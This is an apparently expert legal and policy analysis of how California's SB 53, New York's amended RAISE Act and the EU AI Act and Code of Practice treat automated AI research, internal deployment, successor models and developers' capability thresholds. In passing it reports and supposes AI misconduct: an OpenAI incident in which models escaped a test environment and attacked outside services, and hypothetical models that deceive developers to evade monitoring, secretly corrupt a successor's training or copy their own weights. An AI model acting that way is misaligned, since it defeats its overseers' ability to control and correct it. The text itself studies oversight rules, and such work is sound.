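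The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows how the definition would apply. The models that escaped their test environment both evaded control and carried out cyberattacks. The harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion, but the definition also covers foreseeable harm that has not yet happened. A developer that uses similar models for research would now struggle to argue that a larger escape was unforeseeable.

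The risk of a model evading control is only part of what makes automated AI R&D dangerous. A model that doubles the pace of research while obeying its developer does not evade control. A developer worried about escape could also set a threshold for a model's ability to deceive or get around its monitors without setting one for research ability. METR's sample framework for the EU likewise treats the two abilities separately.

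### Harm from a successor

The definitions are harder to apply when a model does the research behind a successor that causes harm. Suppose a model does most of the work of building its successor, and a year later a terrorist uses the successor to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. The attack meets the harm threshold, happens in a single incident and involves a listed kind of conduct.

SB 53's wording leaves room for this case. It refers to "a frontier model" when describing both the developer's activity and the incident, and the two need not be the same model. On that reading, using the older model for research could pose a catastrophic risk because of what the successor might do. The same reading would cover a research model that secretly corrupted its successor's training, if the successor later escaped and caused a disaster. But in both cases the developer could argue that the risk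 was not "foreseeable and material", or that the older model did not "materially contribute".

SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. To apply these terms to a successor model, the developer has to judge the abilities, safeguards and users of a model that does not exist yet. The evidence is especially thin for secret tampering, which Toner and colleagues call speculative, and a model skilled enough to hide its tampering would give its developer little reason to foresee it.

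A developer's own publications can weaken this defence. Anthropic warns in its policy that faster AI research could lead very quickly to threats in every other field it is concerned about, and it has told investors that it has met its threshold for AI R&D. It could hardly argue afterwards that the danger was unforeseeable. It could still argue that the risk was too small to be material, since METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. A developer that writes openly about the dangers of automated research may therefore give the state a better case than one that never mentions them.

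"Materially contribute" requires a causal link between the older model's research and the harm, but people, data, computing power and other models also go into a successor. Suppose AI alone makes research 1.8 times as fast, as in the earlier worked example, so that a successor due in 18 months arrives in 10. The developer could argue that AI only brought the successor forward by eight months, and that the same model would have done the same harm later. The best reply is that eight months can determine whether a vaccine or a software fix is ready in time. Even then, the developer tests the successor, chooses its safeguards and releases it, and each of those steps is a more immediate cause of the harm than the older model's research. This defence would be much weaker in a closed loop, where the older model chose the direction of research and built the successor while people only checked the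 output.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition as it is. A large enough successor is also a frontier model, so a large frontier developer must assess it for weapons help, cyberattacks and evasion once it exists. The law therefore addresses the harm when developers can test for it, without requiring guesses about future models. The drawback is less warning, because a threshold for research ability would have prompted the developer to start preparing earlier.

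The successor might also be trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. One aim of AI research is to get the same ability from less computing power. In Anthropic's illustration, efficiency triples in a normal year, so after one year a model as capable as one at the legal cutoff needs about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. At double that pace of progress, it needs about 1.1 × 10^25, roughly a ninth of the cutoff. Leading developers will probably use most of these gains to build stronger models instead of smaller ones. But a fixed cutoff becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do as automated research improves.

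### Developers choose their own thresholds

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law does not list those capabilities or set thresholds for them, so the developer decides which capabilities are linked closely enough to catastrophic risk and where to set the thresholds.

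Two developers can therefore disagree about whether AI research ability poses a catastrophic risk and both comply. One might reason that a model able to run its own research could more easily escape control, and set a threshold for that ability. Another might consider the link too remote and set thresholds only for weapons, cyberattacks and evasion. To challenge the second developer, the Attorney General would have to show that AI research ability could pose a catastrophic risk, which depends on the disputed questions of foreseeability and causation.

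The clause also refers to what "a frontier model" can do. OpenAI's High threshold fits this wording easily because it describes a model that works like a good research engineer. Anthropic's acceleration test is harder to fit because it describes the progress of a whole company. A developer could include a test of that kind in its framework, but the test would not by itself establish what a model can do.

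The state could also argue from industry practice, but this argument is weak. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", and several leading developers have thresholds for AI research. However, those thresholds differ too widely to amount to a consensus, and Meta's first framework had none. A developer can also meet the requirement by explaining why it has not adopted a practice. The EU's requirement of a state-of-the-art framework is considerably stricter.

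This freedom was intentional. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the amendments that added capability thresholds to the bill. Developers would have had to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what they had done in response. The enacted law keeps the thresholds but replaces that disclosure with summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results. In a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a September hearing, the committee noted that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

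### New York's definition, and the clause it lost

New York's amended RAISE Act will apply the same definition as California's law from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same harm threshold, three kinds of conduct, "single incident" requirement and exclusions. The law firm Morrison Foerster also treats the definitions as the same in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. AI research capability therefore fits New York's definition as poorly as it fits California's.

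New York's threshold clause differs slightly from California's. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York would therefore require a fuller explanation of any AI research threshold that a developer links to catastrophic risk, but it would not require a developer to create such a threshold.

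New York's legislature originally passed a law that dealt directly with successor models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to describe in detail, in their safety protocols, how they tested whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Critical harm was that law's counterpart to catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly bill introduced in March 2025 already had a similar clause about creating "another foundation model".

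That clause would have avoided several difficulties with the present wording. The older model did not have to escape anyone's control and only had to increase the risk, which is easier to show than a material contribution to the harm. The 2025 law also did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It counted some distilled models as frontier models if their computing cost exceeded $5 million, so it would have covered at least one kind of smaller successor.

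The clause required developers to test their models and describe the tests, but not to set a threshold for AI research. The risk still had to lead to critical harm, meaning harm from CBRN weapons or from crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. A developer could have complied with a fairly shallow test, but it would have had to examine AI research ability in every frontier model before deployment and publish how it did so, subject to redactions.

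New York removed the successor clause when the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text close to California's. The bill's findings do not mention the clause. Lawmakers probably dropped it to make the two states' rules match, not because they thought the danger was unimportant.

California had considered nearly the same clause a year earlier. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that a model could "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable critical harm. Its definition of critical harm also ended with a general category for other grave harms of comparable severity, according to AGORA's archive copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*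 (2024). A regulator could have used that category to argue that harms not listed in the bill also counted.

SB 53 did not revive either provision. The July 2025 version listed four "dangerous capabilities", which did not include self-improvement or autonomous research. Legislators had seen the idea, though. Both analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mention that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) could one day be given the task of "creating its own successor". The remark appears in the background on frontier models, and the committee did not propose a rule to address it.

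| Text | Must tests cover building another model? | Must the harm come from a single incident? | Is there a category for other grave harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | No | A scheme or course of conduct also counts | No |
| SB 53 as enacted | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | No | Yes | No |

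Both states also narrowed the wording on human oversight. The July version of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's earlier draft of the RAISE Act covered serious crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention. The final laws cover such crimes only if there is no meaningful human oversight. People usually supervise research agents loosely, so a developer could now argue that an occasional human check takes an agent's crimes outside that part of the definition. California did broaden its definition by lowering the required number of deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50.

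### Who could widen the definitions

California's law requires regular reviews of some of its definitions, but not of its definition of "catastrophic risk". By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

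An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. No version from July 2025 onwards let an official change what counts as a catastrophic risk.

The department's review must consider developments relevant to the law's purposes, so its report could still describe how far developers have automated their research. It could also recommend a definition of "frontier model" that does not depend only on computing power, which would help cover successors efficient enough to fall below the cutoff. California would need new legislation to add AI research itself to the definition of catastrophic risk, and lawmakers took up the subject in December 2026.

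New York's regulator has more discretion. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad. The office probably could not add an item to the list of conduct, because an agency that implements a statute generally cannot rewrite the statute's definitions. But it could clarify terms that the legislature left open. For example, a rule might settle one doubtful case by providing that a model evades its developer's control when it secretly alters the training of its successor.

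The office could also require more information from developers without changing the definition. It may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency" in line with the act's purpose, and it does not need to find a catastrophic risk first. For example, it might require large developers to report how much of their AI research is led by models, or to state whether they have a threshold for AI research and explain why or why not. A developer could object that such a rule goes beyond the act's purpose, or that the power to "consider" requirements does not clearly include the power to impose them. These objections seem weak against a reporting rule, because the legislature stated that it wanted more transparency. They would be stronger against a rule that made every developer adopt a threshold.

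New York also has a wider process for proposing amendments. The office must include in its annual report any "recommended updates to this article", which covers the whole act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have to vote on them. The first report is due from January 1, 2028, about two months before OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher.

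## Whether the laws reach models used only inside the company

A model can automate AI research for months before its developer releases it, and some models may never leave the company. A law that applies only once a model is on sale would miss much of this research. California and New York require large developers to assess the risks of using their own models inside the company. In the EU, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to a model that only its developer uses.

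Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026) notes that OpenAI staff had access to GPT-4 six months before the public did. It also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them edit experimental code or launch training runs. No customer gets such permissions. User reports, press coverage and outside testing can alert a regulator to a problem with a released model. Internal models don't get this outside scrutiny, so the regulator depends on what the developer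 chooses or has to disclose.

### The argument that the AI Act starts at the market

Article 2 of the AI Act treats AI models differently from AI systems, which are models combined with the software and tools that let people use them. The Act covers a company that places an AI system on the EU market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a developer that gives a model only to its own researchers has not placed it on the market and has no duties for it under the Act.

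Two other provisions support this reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 97 adds an exemption for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

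The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example in which a model used only inside a company counts as placed on the market, if the company uses it for work that is essential to something it supplies to others or that affects the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support covering internal use in general, but quotes only the words about internal processes and omits the conditions that narrow it.

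Whether AI research meets those conditions is debatable. A developer could argue that its current products work without the new model. The Commission could reply that the research produces the next product, and that the same model often writes code for the current ones. That reply would be convincing at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, but less so for a model that a company reserves for long-term research.

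### The argument that internal use counts

The main argument for covering internal models also comes from recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper rely on this part of the recital, as does Pistillo. To do useful research, a model needs computing power, tools and access to the company's code. Connecting it to these makes it part of an AI system, and giving the system to staff arguably puts it into service. On this reading, the Act would exclude only models that are not connected to anything.

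The exemption for purely internal processes may not help frontier developers either. In the copy of recital 97 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A developer could answer that the recital then excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before market placement from the category of general-purpose models, so they cannot be general-purpose models with systemic risk. That answer works only if the model has no other use, which is hard to claim for one also used to write product code or review contracts.

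Article 2(8) leaves more internal use within the Act than it first appears to. Pistillo reads it as exempting research on a model before anyone puts it into use, but not research that the developer later uses the model to do. On this reading, training and testing a new model would be outside the Act, but using it to build its successor would not. The distinction makes sense, though it may be hard to apply. Kwon and Casper observe that a company can move gradually from trying out a model to relying on it, with no clear moment at which it goes into service.

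A developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, while using AI to make training runs more efficient would be product-oriented.

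The analogy is imperfect because some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. But a developer would struggle to show that it built a general-purpose model only for science if it planned to sell that model or its successors.

Another argument for covering internal AI systems that contain general-purpose models rests on the Act's purpose. If the Act covered other internal systems but not these, it would reach weaker, specialised models and miss the most capable ones.

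The argument that the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company has two weaknesses. First, it relies heavily on a recital, which cannot override an article, and Article 2 omits "putting into service" for general-purpose models. Second, putting a system into service for one's own use means use "in the Union", so an American developer that restricts a research model to its staff in California might not be covered. Pistillo notes that the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, for instance if the company shares research results with a European office. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, not systems, so this provision may not extend those duties to the research model.

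The argument for coverage is therefore reasonably strong if staff in the EU use a frontier model for product-oriented research, and weak if only staff outside the EU do. The European Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, but its *General FAQ* says that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the Code adds for signatories

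The Code covers internal use in much more detail than the Act. Its glossary defines "use" as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", so the term includes a signatory's own use as well as its customers'. When writing their frameworks, signatories must take into account the models they are developing and using. They must also assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it is placed on the market. In risk assessment, "model" covers versions with few or no safeguards, so an internal helpful-only version counts.

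However, the glossary does not settle the dispute over market placement. It defines a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope. The definition of "use" therefore affects what a signatory must do about a covered model, but not which models are covered.

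For a model that later reaches the EU market, the lifecycle duties clearly cover internal use before release. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and to include all the provider's later development of the model. The duties therefore also cover some versions that no customer will use. If a company further trains a model it already sells to make an internal research agent, the agent still counts as part of the model on sale.

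If a company trains a model in a new pre-training run and never releases it, the model has no such connection to the market. Whether the Act covers it depends entirely on the disputed meaning of market placement. The developer may not know at first which case applies, because it can start using a model before deciding whether to sell it.

Early notification reduces this uncertainty only a little. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, so the notice may come before training starts. But the notice mainly covers the estimated computing power and how the provider calculated it, and the provider does not have to explain what it will use the model for. The Commission also describes the duty in its FAQ as applying to models "to be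 placed on the EU market". A developer that planned to keep a model to itself could cite that wording to argue that the duty does not apply.

Before release, signatories can mostly rely on the Code's "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance, which can depend on time, training compute, or the tools and access a model has. A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment if the results call for one, and always before placing the model on the market. It may continue to develop or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. But it does not have to send the AI Office the results of its early tests as they come in.

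### What a Model Report reveals about AI-assisted research

Once a signatory places a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report, several parts of which deal directly with automated AI R&D. Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Because this covers past use, the description must include the months before release. The requirement applies whether or not the signatory thinks the research use is dangerous.

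Under Measure 7.3, the signatory gives a high-level description of how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones, and any new safeguards it intends to apply to them. A company that uses an unreleased research model to improve a product it sells should therefore mention that help in its report on the product, even if the research model is outside the Act. But a "high-level" description might be only a sentence long, and it need not name the research model or state how much of the work that model does.

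Measure 7.5 requires signatories to report material changes in the "systemic risk landscape" that result from the model's development, release or use and affect how risks should be assessed or reduced. The examples include a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency, newly found ways to improve capabilities, and written reasoning that people find harder to follow. None of the examples mentions AI speeding up research, but a signatory would still have to report such an architecture if a model discovered it. The signatory would also struggle to argue that a doubling of the pace of research was irrelevant, because it would shorten the time for which any safety assessment remained valid.

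Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in how the model is used, further training, access to more tools, and more computing power for running the model. A change from helping researchers with code to running their experiments could qualify on several of these grounds.

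However, the signatory decides what is material. Kwon and Casper warn that a company may judge each small change to an internal system immaterial even if the changes add up to a large one. The Code partly guards against this by requiring an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip that update if the model has not changed, it is as safe as an already assessed model, or a more capable one will be on the market in less than a month.

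The AI Office receives these reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive information, which could easily include a company's description of its automated research.

### California and New York address internal use directly

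California's duties apply whether or not a company releases its model. Under the California Legislature's text, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a large enough model. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, which matters if someone tries to steal a research model.

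The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper consider the lack of a definition of "extensively" a critical ambiguity because it leaves unclear when development becomes regulated use. The term could refer, for example, to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The ambiguity affects only this review, because the duties to assess risks from internal use and to send summaries to the state apply to internal use of any extent.

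More importantly, all these duties cover only catastrophic risk, which probably does not include a model doubling the pace of research as instructed. A company could examine in detail whether its research agents might escape, yet never assess the consequences if they succeed at their work.

New York's provisions are nearly identical to California's, according to Kwon and Casper, who wrote shortly before the governor signed the final version in March 2026. They note two differences that matter for internal use. First, large developers must file a statement with New York before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. The state learns which companies it oversees, but not which models they use internally. Second, New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A research model developed and used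 only in California could fall outside it.

### What the quarterly summaries contain and who sees them

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. New York also requires quarterly summaries.

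California requires the public report that accompanies a new model's release to include summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. It does not list what a summary about internal use must contain, so a developer does not have to name the models it assessed, attach test results or state how much of its research AI does. Kwon and Casper object that regulators must take the company's account at face value because they receive no underlying data and have no independent way to check it.

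A company violates the act if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This rule deters lies better than omissions, because a short summary could truthfully report a low risk of escape without mentioning the pace of research.

The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act allows the state to pass reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. Kwon and Casper suggest that the state may pass on the summaries too, but the clause they cite does not mention them. The act also does not expressly provide for sharing the summaries with the Attorney General, although only the Attorney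 General can sue a developer for breaking the law.

This secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about how the system has worked since January 2026. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but the report is required to contain anonymised, combined information only about safety incidents, not about internal-use summaries. Much of the public evidence on internal use in 2026 came from documents that companies chose to release, such as Anthropic's August Risk Report and OpenAI's figures on agent-workdays. Even those can leave out the most important number, as the public Risk Report did with Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration. California's act does not require a summary to include such a figure.

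Employees are another possible source of information, and may be the only witnesses to a problem with an internal model. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection would help less with a concern about speed alone, since the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

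### A model used internally for six months

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code settles its plans for a new model on January 11, 2027. Training will use more than 10^26 operations, so all three sets of rules could be relevant. Staff in California and New York start using the model for AI research on June 1, and the company releases it worldwide on December 1. It sends both states a summary at the end of each quarter. It already sells an older model, whose last Model Report dates from March 15.

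| Date in 2027 | EU AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 25 | Notice that the model will pass the computing threshold | Nothing required | The company's registration, which need not describe the model |
| June 1: internal use starts | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| June 30 | Nothing required | Summary of any completed assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California |
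| September 15 | Updated report on the older model, with outline plans for AI-assisted development | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| September 30 | Nothing required | Next summary | Next summary |
| December 1: release | Model Report, including past use in AI research, or an interim report | Public report on the model's catastrophic risks | Public report on the model's catastrophic risks |
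| By December 22 | Full Model Report, if the company delayed it | Nothing required | Nothing required |

California and New York could learn of the internal use after 29 days. If it had begun just after a summary, they might have waited three months, or longer if the company had chosen a longer schedule. The AI Office might get a hint of the use in September, from the report on the older model, but would receive a direct account only in December. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit how the model has been used. If it does, the Office might not learn how the model had contributed to AI research until almost seven months after the work began.

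The AI Office would learn about the model later than the states, but it would get information more relevant to automated AI R&D. In December, the company would have to describe to the office the model's role in developing other models. The June summary might mention only the risk of escape, and later summaries would not have to be more specific about research.

An incident could require the developer to disclose some of this information sooner. Suppose the model deceives its developer on August 2 to evade monitoring. If this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to California within 15 days, by August 17. New York's deadline is 72 hours, or August 5. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt. California's form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

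The Code's reporting deadlines depend more on the harm done. Evading a monitor might not trigger a deadline, but if the model copied its own weights out of secure storage or attacked another company's computers, the signatory would have five days to report it to the AI Office. The OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which unreleased models attacked outside services, resembles the second case. The same attack might not be a critical safety incident in California if the model did not deceive the developer and nobody was injured.

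If the company decided in November not to release the model, the AI Office would not receive a Model Report on it, unless internal use already counted as market placement. Updates on the older model could still mention AI-assisted development in general terms. California and New York would continue to receive summaries as long as the company assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither state would require the company to publish a report on the model.

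## Which of the developers' thresholds become legally binding

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to set a threshold for AI research, but a developer can bind itself to one by including it in a document the law requires it to follow. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and comply with" a published safety framework. Davis Polk points out that the law goes beyond disclosure, because the developer has to follow whatever practices its framework describes.

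The duty applies only to that document. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework to comply with the law and a separate policy of their own, which contains their well-known AI research thresholds. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI R&D. The security projects, logging and outside review it had planned for that point came from a policy it calls voluntary.

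The same question will arise elsewhere. New York's framework requirement takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on developers to write and follow their own frameworks.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with capability tiers for these risks. AI R&D is not on the list, although Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had two thresholds for it at the time. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to argue that its models would not sabotage the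 company, so the framework's sabotage tiers may cover a research model that works against its developer. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests a tier for the pace of research. Anthropic says the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it goes beyond the law or differs from it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. It covers the Code's four specified risks and mentions self-improvement only as a possible cause of loss of control. It defines three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive, and whether it might act without authorisation. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best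 experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control.

OpenAI does not mention AI research in any of the tiers, although it is a complex project. The tiers also omit the two main yardsticks in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, a capable engineer assisting every researcher and a fivefold acceleration of progress. OpenAI writes that the tiers are still exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". This seems to imply that it has settled how to measure self-improvement, but the tiers contain no such measure.

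The consequences differ too. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would halt development of a model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises appropriate safeguards in general, without tying any particular one to a loss-of-control tier, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, when the risk is that a model gets around its oversight.

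California appears to have a weak case for enforcing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that this document and the *Frontier Governance Framework* "together describe OpenAI's practices", but it expressly names the latter as its framework under SB 53 and reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. The EU's AI Office is better placed than California because it receives the full EU framework, which may contain more detail on AI research than the public summary.

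Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps both AI research thresholds from the previous version and groups them with misalignment in a single domain. Google treats research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that can worsen misuse, misalignment and wider social risks. It also added an earlier warning level for models so stealthy and aware of their situation that Google can no longer rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

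Google does not say whether it relies on this document under SB 53 or the Code. Parts of it follow the Code closely. For example, Google will review the framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined". If Google relies on this document under SB 53, its AI research thresholds are enforceable in California, unlike OpenAI's.

Even so, a binding document only holds a developer to the commitments it contains. Google states firmly that "high-risk" internal use, with automating AI research as one of its examples, will take place only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. A model at either research threshold also needs a safety case. These conditions apply to use and release, but not to further development of the model. Google is much less firm about security. It recommends a security level for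 each threshold but accepts other protection that it considers adequate, for instance if competitors' similar models are no better protected. A regulator could therefore check whether Google had held the internal review, but would find it hard to show that its security was too weak.

| Document | Legal role | Where AI research appears | Compared with the voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other legal requirements | Not among the listed risks; sabotage and loss of control come closest | The RSP has a threshold of its own for AI R&D |
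| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 framework and public summary of the EU framework | A possible cause of loss of control, with no tier that measures it | The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Not stated | In a joint domain with misalignment, with two thresholds | Google publishes its voluntary thresholds in this same document |

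### How a tier can include AI research or leave it out

METR's sample framework shows that a developer can write a tier for AI research into a legal document without much difficulty. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and placed it in the public domain, so any company can copy it. The November 2025 version draws mainly on the Code and also on SB 53, with a key that shows which passages come from each. METR says it does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

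In that version, a model reaches METR's AI R&D tier if it succeeds half the time on machine learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, up from eight in METR's August draft. A model still also qualifies if it doubles researchers' speed, which METR now defines as producing the same gain in AI development as making every researcher at the company twice as fast. METR also raises the protection it asks for the model's weights from the third to the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

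If Claude Mythos Preview did as well on machine learning projects as on METR's software tasks, where it reached at least 16 hours, it would be over the August threshold and possibly far below the November one. For cyber offence, METR kept its eight-hour tier and added a second at 40 hours, but for AI R&D it replaced the lower tier, so a developer that did the same would lose the earlier warning.

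A model that can complete those 40-hour projects, follows instructions and cannot evade its monitors would reach the AI R&D tier in METR's sample. Its developer would then need an outside organisation to approve its safety case before using the model internally. In OpenAI's document, the same model arguably has the expertise for Tier 2 but lacks the ability to evade detection. OpenAI does not say whether Tier 2 requires both, so it could plausibly classify this model as Tier 1.

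The model might also reach METR's separate tier for sabotage. METR now lists several indicators, any one of which is enough to reach that tier, including succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks longer than eight hours. A strong research model could well do that, so a developer with only a sabotage tier might at least notice the model in time, but the developer's safeguards would still be designed for a disloyal model.

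### Breaking a threshold

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as a large frontier developer, which would have revenue just above $500 million. The EU's ceiling of 3% would be about $15 million for the same company. The total in California could be higher if a court counted several violations, for example one for each model released in breach of a threshold.

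The EU's larger fines are for breaches of the AI Act. A signatory that ignored one of its own tiers would break a commitment under the Code and lose the simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act. The Commission would still have to show that the company had failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. An ignored tier would be good evidence of that failure, since the company had itself decided that models at that level needed more protection.

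SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. A company that falsely announced it had completed a safety case promised in its framework would violate the act twice, by breaking the framework and by making the false statement. This rule does not cover statements about compliance with a separate voluntary policy. The act covers those only if they also concern catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, which again raises the question of whether AI research poses a catastrophic risk.

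### Changing or removing one

A developer that no longer wants a threshold can usually remove it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The developer does not need approval for the change, and the public may learn of it only after it has taken effect.

Suppose a developer's SB 53 framework requires a safety case before heavy internal use of any model that can do a research engineer's job. On March 1, tests show that a new model has reached that level. If the developer starts heavy internal use on March 5 without a safety case, it breaks the law. If it deletes the requirement on March 4, it probably doesn't break the law, but it must publish its reasons by April 3. The state could challenge those reasons if they were false or misleading, but SB 53 does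 not require them to be good.

The Code is stricter about framework updates. A signatory must keep a changelog that explains how and why it updated its framework, with a version number and date, and must promptly send the AI Office the new version. The new version must also be state of the art, which would make it hard for a leading developer to drop a tier for AI research while its competitors kept theirs.

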